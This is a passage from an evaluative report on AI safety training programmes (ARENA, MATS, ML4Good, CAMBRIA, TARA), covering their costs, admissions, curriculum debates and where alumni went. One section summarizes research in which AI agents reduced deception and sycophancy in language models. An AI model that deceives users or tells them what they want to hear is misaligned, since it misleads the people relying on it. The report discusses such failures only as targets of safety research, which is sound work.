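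Even a complete list of destinations would be hard to interpret, because participants may already have had relevant expertise. Liza Tennant took part in ARENA 5.0 and was a researcher at Google DeepMind by the time she came back to speak to the 6.0 cohort, less than four months later. According to ARENA, she already knew enough about reinforcement learning during 5.0 to give her own cohort a guest talk on it.

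MATS has done the kind of follow-up that ARENA lacks. In 2024, it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which ran in summer 2023, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. People who have left a field are less likely to answer a survey about it, but even if no non-respondents were working on alignment, the share of all alumni would be about 36% (0.46 × 0.78). More recently, MATS put the share working directly in AI safety or security at about 80%.

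The MATS figures give a lower limit on how many alumni were still doing AI safety work months or years later, and ARENA has no such number. They can't be used to estimate ARENA's results, because MATS lasts about three months and tends to take people who are further along. They also don't show how many of those alumni would have ended up in the field anyway.

### Does ARENA mainly pick the right people?

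The most detailed public argument about ARENA's value followed *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a LessWrong post by a MATS research manager who had been a participant and a TA at ARENA. The manager thought ARENA was "obviously valuable" but doubted that its exercises were the reason. The exercises are small and self-contained, with a correct answer and ready-made tests, whereas researchers have to choose the experiment, set up the computing and decide whether an odd result means anything. ARENA also supplies most of the training settings, so participants get little practice at finding good ones or working out whether bad ones are causing a problem.

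If the exercises aren't what helps alumni do well, the research manager's first alternative explanation was signalling, meaning that other programmes take people more seriously once a selective course has accepted them. As evidence, the post noted that many participants had already done safety research before ARENA, so they presumably didn't need the training. It also noted that at least four people from ARBOx, a two-week course in Oxford based on ARENA's material, had gone on to selective fellowships, one at Anthropic, two at LASR Labs and one at MATS. If two weeks are enough for that, it isn't clear what ARENA's other three weeks add.

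James Hindmarch, who leads ARENA's programme, found neither point convincing. He took the ARBOx results as a sign that a structured course makes people better applicants. The research manager then conceded that "signalling" might be the wrong word. The four would probably have got into those fellowships without ARBOx, because all these programmes select for similar qualities.

That claim is different, and more damaging for a funder. If ARENA works as a signal, it at least helps its participants and may help employers find good people sooner, but if it only selects people who would have succeeded anyway, it doesn't change their careers. Four success stories aren't enough to tell which is true, or to rule out that ARBOx taught those four people a great deal.

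Hindmarch said that ARENA had looked at applicants near the borderline for admission and found that attending did have an effect. This is a much better comparison than before-and-after ratings, because people who just get in and people who just miss out should be about equally able, so selection is unlikely to explain why the first group does better afterwards. But ARENA has not published the analysis, its size or even which outcomes it counted, and with cohorts this small there can't be many people near the borderline. Hindmarch also pointed out that signalling could explain the effect, since a borderline applicant who gets in receives both the training and the credential.

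According to ARENA, the 5.0 participants who already had jobs came largely because the material would help them do the work. This suggests they valued the training itself, since someone with a signed offer has little use for another credential. Another commenter made a similar point about people who do ARENA after MATS, which is the stronger credential. The research manager replied that doing ARENA after MATS might even look bad, because employers would wonder why the person needed it. That seems to strengthen the commenter's point, because anyone who goes anyway must want something other than the signal. One respondent to the MATS survey wished they had done MATS a year later, after picking up more machine-learning skills at ARENA.

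According to survey figures from an ARBOx organiser, participants in its second run agreed, at an average of 9.15 out of 10, that it had helped them develop technical skills for AI safety. They agreed much less with statements about signalling. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who have just finished a course know whether they learned something but can't yet know whether its name will help them get a job. The organiser acknowledged that such answers can mislead, and ARBOx was carrying out a six-month follow-up.

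The organiser also explained that two weeks could do so much because much of ARBOx's value comes from confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, most of which people probably gain early on. ARENA's surveys fit this explanation only partly. When ARENA asked about the most valuable thing they had gained, participants in 6.0 mentioned personal connections 14 times, confidence 13 times and skills 11 times. In 8.0, participants mentioned skills 18 times, connections 12 times and confidence five times.

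### Exercises or research sprints

The research manager wanted to replace the exercises with four one-week research sprints. One would be on interpretability, one on evaluations and one on fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In the last, participants would choose their own subject or improve open-source software. An optional first week would cover practical matters such as renting processors and writing code with AI tools. MATS fellows could act as mentors for a week at a time. Applicants would have to know ARENA's existing material before they arrived, and would take a test on it.

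That last condition drew the strongest objections. One commenter calculated that someone who spent a day on one set of exercises every two weeks would need most of a year to qualify. The research manager, who had done only two of the five large interpretability sets as a participant and still taught that week as a TA, thought people could skim much of the material. Hindmarch agreed that sprints would probably do more for people who already knew the material, but he expected few such applicants because people generally struggle to get through it alone. He also thought that sprints would need at least as much support from TAs, and that the field already had many research programmes and relatively few that taught skills.

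A former participant who had since completed MATS agreed with the research manager. They thought that most of the really valuable content would fit into a week, and that solving the exercises had not made them a noticeably better researcher. They most valued the confidence to do research, the validation of getting in, the friends they made and the people they met at LISA. They still thought that, for most people in AI safety, doing ARENA was almost certainly better than not doing it.

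The research manager agreed with that too. By the end, the disagreement was about whether four weeks of sprints would beat four weeks of exercises, and nobody argued that ARENA was useless. ARENA's surveys provide no evidence on this because every cohort got the exercises. Of the 19 people who answered ARBOx's survey, 14 were happy with two weeks and five wanted longer, but this doesn't settle the question either, because ARBOx also spends most of its time on exercises, with three days for a project.

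The best argument for keeping the exercises is that the two sides have different people in mind. The research manager regards ARENA's participants as halfway to being researchers, which is fair for the eight people in ARENA 8.0 who came from safety jobs or fellowships. But a particle physicist who has never trained a transformer might well spend most of a week-long project stuck on a software error.

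### What coding agents change

The former participant also argued that AI coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, can now handle much of the detail in the exercises. The evidence for this has since become much stronger. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten known problems in language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them, and used the scores on safety benchmarks to improve them. They significantly reduced all ten problems while largely preserving the models' general abilities. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

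Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the safety gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. Starting the agents off with human ideas did not improve their results.

This weakens the case for a course that teaches people to implement known methods, and for some research sprints. The agents did well because every problem came with a benchmark, so they could tell at once whether a change had helped. A participant who spends a week trying to raise a score on an existing benchmark is practising something that agents already do better, even if the project has no answer key.

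AI systems were much weaker at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% expected from random guessing and an estimated 77% for an experienced human. With so few pairs, chance could almost explain the model's lead over guessing, but it is a less likely explanation for the gap between the model and humans. One reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model had done little reasoning and no web searches, so both might do better with more effort.

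These results support the research manager's view that judgement is the scarcer skill. They don't show that a beginner can acquire it in four weeks or without the technical groundwork. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and plan projects well, was perhaps the hardest skill to develop. The interviewees still wanted candidates with deeper technical training of the kind bootcamps give. Senior engineers got far more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accepted bad code because they couldn't see its flaws. But organisations expected to need fewer junior people for purely technical work within two to five years.

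For now, MATS still advises applicants to attend bootcamps such as ARENA. ARENA has moved a little towards sprints, adding a hackathon to ARENA 8.0 so that participants had two chances to run their own project. Participants' most popular suggestions for future cohorts included lessons on working with coding agents, and some wanted more help telling a good evaluation from a bad one.

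## ML4Good and the other bootcamps that were funded

ML4Good is closer to an entry-level programme than ARENA, which says it is not truly one. Each ML4Good camp is residential and takes about 20 people for eight to ten days. It teaches a lighter version of some of ARENA's material and spends much of the remaining time on how AI could cause a catastrophe and what participants might do about it. Open Philanthropy gave about $1.2 million for these camps, a little under two-thirds of what it gave for ARENA.

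### A camp for people who are still deciding

ML4Good began in France in 2022 as a project of EffiSciences, a nonprofit that encourages scientists to work on pressing global problems. Carolina Oliveira, who has since left ML4Good's staff, told Gergő Gaspar in an interview that the founder tried hackathons, online courses, talks and a bootcamp to find out how to get people involved in AI safety for the long term. By her account, the founder concluded that the bootcamp was the most cost-effective way to get people to commit to the field full-time.

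ML4Good does not appear to have published the numbers behind that comparison, and a ten-day camp probably attracts keener people than an evening talk does.

When advertising a camp in Colombia, ML4Good described a ten-day timetable that combined coding with talks, workshops and discussions on model evaluations, risk models (accounts of how AI could lead to disaster), and corporate and international governance. Participants spent an afternoon reviewing research papers and two and a half days on a project of their own. The final days also included career planning and one-to-one mentoring. Most days at the British camp in March 2024 ran from 9am to 9pm, according to *My experience at ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp*.

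MLAB had left alignment mostly to an optional day and to question sessions in an optional week. ML4Good put the arguments about risk into everyone's timetable, so it covered technical material in less depth. The project and the reading afternoon leave about seven days of a ten-day camp for all the coding, talks and career advice. ARENA spends longer than that on transformers and reinforcement learning alone. Oliveira said that ML4Good had adapted parts of its curriculum directly from ARENA but had added material to help participants make informed choices about what to work on.

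This trade makes sense if participants need direction more than technical skill. One participant in a 2025 French camp wrote that they left with a step-by-step plan for contributing to the field, which they had lacked before. A camp can also help a capable programmer realize that they would rather work on policy. ARENA's before-and-after skill ratings would not measure that kind of benefit.

The participants are correspondingly varied. *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024*, a participant's account, mentions physicists, philosophers, linguists and serial entrepreneurs. ML4Good has since added camps on governance and strategy. Oliveira described plans for the first one in which about 40% of the curriculum came from the technical camps and the rest included the EU's AI Act and workshops on talking to lawmakers and the public. *Experience report ML4Good AI Governance Bootcamp Lyon May*, also by a participant,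 recommends the camp to mid-career people who worry that they don't belong in the field, but says it is probably too broad for anyone already set on alignment research.

### Who gets in

ML4Good usually gets 130 to 150 applications for a camp, interviews about 40 people and accepts 20. It used to choose people from a written form alone. It added the interview because applicants had begun writing their answers with language models, which can produce convincing statements of motivation for someone who has none. The interview lasts about 15 minutes and has three or four questions. Oliveira said technical background was relevant, but candidates' plans and intentions mattered more.

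ML4Good first recruited students at the founder's university, probably at master's and doctoral level, but now also looks for people with work experience. Oliveira said the board thought there was less time left before very capable AI arrived, so it wanted people who could contribute at once instead of going through several fellowships first. Oliveira added that professionals were easier to place in jobs outside academia. By spring 2026, ML4Good was "especially excited about early- to late-career professionals" who could soon contribute directly.

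ML4Good's applicants are earlier in their safety careers than ARENA's, but they may already have made up their minds about AI safety. For its summer and autumn 2026 courses, ML4Good (2026) asked for people who had already taken a first step, such as an introductory course, a local group's events or extensive reading. As with MLAB and ARENA, this prior interest makes it hard to tell how much difference the course made.

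### Four grants

| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Effective Altruism Germany | €37,098 |
| May 2024 | Effective Altruism Germany | €53,000 ($57,000) |
| January 2025 | ML4Good | £114,504 ($140,382) |
| After January 2025 | ML4Good | £709,496 ($954,911) over two years |

According to Open Philanthropy, the May 2024 grant was for a single ten-day camp in Germany. This was probably the camp that ML4Good (2024) advertised for 23 September to 3 October that year. The two later grants went to ML4Good itself, for camps in general. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025) records the smaller grant, and Good Ventures records the larger. Together they make up the £824,000 that the funder now lists for ML4Good.

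Open Philanthropy at first paid for one camp at a time and later for two years of camps, and the last grant was more than six times the size of the one before. The grants' stated purpose, to help "early-career professionals" develop skills related to machine learning and AI alignment, stayed almost the same, but it no longer describes the whole programme. Four of the ten camps ML4Good had advertised for 2026 by that summer were on governance and strategy, and the spring call welcomed people late in their careers.

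### What a place costs

Oliveira put the average budget at about €30,000 per camp, or €1,500 for each of 20 participants. The cheapest she mentioned cost €22,000 for 20 people over eight days, or €1,100 each. The most expensive cost about €40,000. ML4Good had planned it for 30 people but only 26 came, which made it about €1,540 each. The largest expense is staff (including the teacher, two to four TAs and sometimes a cook), followed by the venue. Participants get free teaching, food and accommodation but normally pay for their own travel.

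The German grant, at €53,000, was well above the cost of the most expensive camp Oliveira recalled. She said camps had probably cost more when ML4Good organised them one at a time, which may partly explain the difference. The grant may also have paid for staff time outside the camp, or the organisers may not have spent all of it.

ML4Good was running 12 camps in the year of the interview, probably 2025, because the first governance camp had not yet taken place. Those camps would have about 240 places, close to the 250 students a year reported by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. ML4Good therefore reached more people in one year than ARENA is known to have taught in all its cohorts. Twelve average camps would cost €360,000, or about £310,000 at 2025 exchange rates, and the two-year grant provides about £355,000 a year. The grant could have paid for all 12 camps, leaving about £45,000 a year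 for anything outside the camp budgets, such as the salaries of the two full-time staff.

At a rough estimate of £10,100, a place at ARENA costs nearly eight times as much as one at ML4Good, but ARENA's course is about three times as long. ML4Good also saves money by hiring most of its teachers for one camp at a time and by running some camps in cheaper countries. Oliveira mentioned that costs are much lower in Brazil and Colombia than in Britain. ML4Good held a camp in Singapore in September 2025 and advertised others in South Africa and Canada for 2026. It does not appear to have published a total number of camps or participants since 2022.

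### Where ML4Good's alumni went

In its advertisements, ML4Good says that alumni have gone on to the UK's AI Security Institute, the European Commission, MATS, the Future of Life Institute and CeSIA, among others, but it doesn't say how many went to each. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who wrote the original ML4Good curriculum, co-founded CeSIA, so the camps may have partly served to recruit people for it, as MLAB did for Redwood. The participant at the German camp reported that many people there later applied to programmes such as MATS or formed hackathon teams, but didn't say how many applications succeeded.

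ML4Good's impact assessment, written for a funding application and published in 2026, goes further than a list of employers. ML4Good chose the outcomes to measure before it surveyed alumni, reported how many replied, and tried to adjust for those who did not. It also calculated a cost per outcome that included its overheads. But it had not followed up rejected applicants or any other comparison group, though it said it would aim to do so for its next cohort.

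Average figures may also be misleading if a few participants account for most of the impact. Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants to courses like ML4Good guessed that the best three people in a camp often go on to have more impact than the other dozen combined. If that is right, €1,500 a place is a poor measure of value, because most of the benefit depends on whether those three came and whether the camp changed what they did, and they may be the people who needed it least.

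### The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative

In January 2023, Open Philanthropy made two grants totalling $284,629 to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a nonprofit in Massachusetts. The grants funded machine learning bootcamps in Berkeley and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for people who wanted to work on alignment, and a student research programme on AI at Harvard and MIT. Open Philanthropy did not say how much of the money was for the bootcamps.

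Bootcamps took place in Berkeley and Boston in early 2023. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* mentions them, along with one in Cambridge, as forerunners of its own two-week course in England. That course used a curriculum based on MLAB and assumed no machine learning experience. The Berkeley and Boston bootcamps were very probably CBAI's, since their dates and places match the grants. CBAI does not appear to have published how many people attended or what they did next.

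Its current course is CAMBRIA, which compresses ARENA's curriculum into three weeks. The first edition had 20 participants. Most came from leading American universities or from San Francisco, but others came from Australia, Vietnam and Argentina with generous travel support. The fullest public description is *CAMBRIA's 1st edition*, by the participant from Argentina, who had already attended or worked on several AI safety programmes.

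The author recommended CAMBRIA wholeheartedly and thought its TAs were better than those at top universities. Participants worked in pairs and used almost no AI help on the exercises, but could use as much as they liked on the capstone project. Writing code by hand gave the author a greater sense of ownership over what they built. ARENA's participants, by contrast, asked for lessons on working with coding agents.

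The account also describes problems with shortening ARENA. The exercises come in notebooks, which mix explanations with code for the participant to complete, and CAMBRIA had not cut them down enough for a three-week course. The author found it easy to lose sight of the larger subject among the details, and thought the capstone was too compressed. They wanted some exercises removed and review sessions added. This is one person's opinion, though another commenter called it "spot on", and it suggests that cutting ARENA from five weeks to three makes it more than two-fifths less useful.

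There is no public count of where CAMBRIA's participants went. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) said in a 2026 job advertisement, *Workshops and Events Lead*, that some of its fellows had joined Redwood Research and Goodfire, an interpretability company. Those fellows were in its summer research fellowship, a separate programme, so their jobs are not evidence of where bootcamp participants went.

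Open Philanthropy also paid for a summer camp in Switzerland and made grants for security bootcamps. The security bootcamps train people to protect AI systems from hackers and thieves, whereas ARENA and ML4Good focus mainly on what a system might do even if nobody attacks it.

### Fourteen Saturdays in Australia

All these courses require people to leave work or study for a week or more. TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, tried to avoid that by meeting every Saturday from 9:30am to 5pm. It ran in Sydney and Melbourne from 1 March to 31 May 2025, with participants meeting in their own city. They worked in pairs, changing partners each week, and a TA helped remotely. The organisers were considering New Zealand for later runs.

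TARA used ARENA's material with permission and covered about one ARENA day each week. At that pace the full course would have taken 25 weeks, so the organisers left out reinforcement learning, an omission several participants regretted. The programme had three weeks on foundations, five on transformers and interpretability, three on evaluations and three on projects. Outside the project weeks, participants studied for an average of 3 hours 25 minutes between sessions.

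TARA admitted 21 of its 46 applicants, without interviews, and 19 of the 21 (90%) finished. This is a high completion rate for a part-time course. One reason may be that each participant paid a deposit of A$150 and got A$165 back if they attended at least ten sessions and completed a project.

The course cost A$18,880, or A$899 (about US$580) per person admitted. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, funded it; TARA does not list Open Philanthropy among its supporters. The organisers mostly worked as volunteers and got both venues free, so running the same course with paid staff would cost more. But they estimated that each extra participant would add only A$382 until they needed a second TA. Participants could also keep their jobs during the course.

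TARA asked participants how likely they would have been to complete ARENA's curriculum alone, which ARENA's estimates of self-study time don't cover. The 19 finishers put their chance at 41.8% on average, and nine of them put it at 30% or lower. These are guesses by people who had just enjoyed the course and had completed only part of that curriculum. If the guesses are roughly right, though, a weekly meeting and a deposit can get some people through material they would otherwise have given up on, at a small fraction of the cost of a residential course.

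By the time TARA published its report, one participant had accepted a place on a research programme and three had found part-time AI safety roles, which TARA credited directly to experience from their projects. Fifteen of the 19 were more motivated to work in the field than before. One, who had not given up a job to take part, was less motivated, mainly because the material was so difficult.

| Programme | Length | Level | Cost per participant | Evidence on alumni |
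|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML4Good | 8 days, previously 10 | New to AI safety work; some technical background for the technical camps | About €1,500 | Employers named without counts; alumni survey with no comparison group |
| CBAI bootcamps, 2023 | | People who want to work on alignment | | |
| CAMBRIA | 3 weeks | Strong programmers with varied knowledge of the subject | | |
| TARA | 14 weeks, part-time | Software engineers, students and academic researchers | A$899 | One research programme place and three part-time safety roles among 19 finishers |
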